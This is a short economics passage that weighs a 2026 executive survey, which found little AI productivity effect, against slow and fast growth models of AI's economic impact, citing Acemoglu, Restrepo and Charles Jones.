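In a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on productivity. An executive would probably not notice an effect as small as the one Acemoglu estimates. The average gain could also be larger than the answers suggest. If the other tenth of firms had become 5 per cent more productive, the average gain would be 0.5 per cent. But the survey makes it hard to believe that AI has already transformed most businesses.

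The same result would be unsurprising under either model, because better thinking helps a weak-link economy little while other tasks stay the same, and Restrepo's conclusions apply only once AI can do all essential work. Charles Jones also notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy.

The survey is harder to reconcile with the fast simulation, where growth starts above 4 per cent and passes 6 per cent by 2030. If American growth is still around 2 per cent in 2030, machines across the economy are not improving as fast as computers did. In the slow simulation, growth can stay near 2 per cent for decades, so it will take much longer to test.
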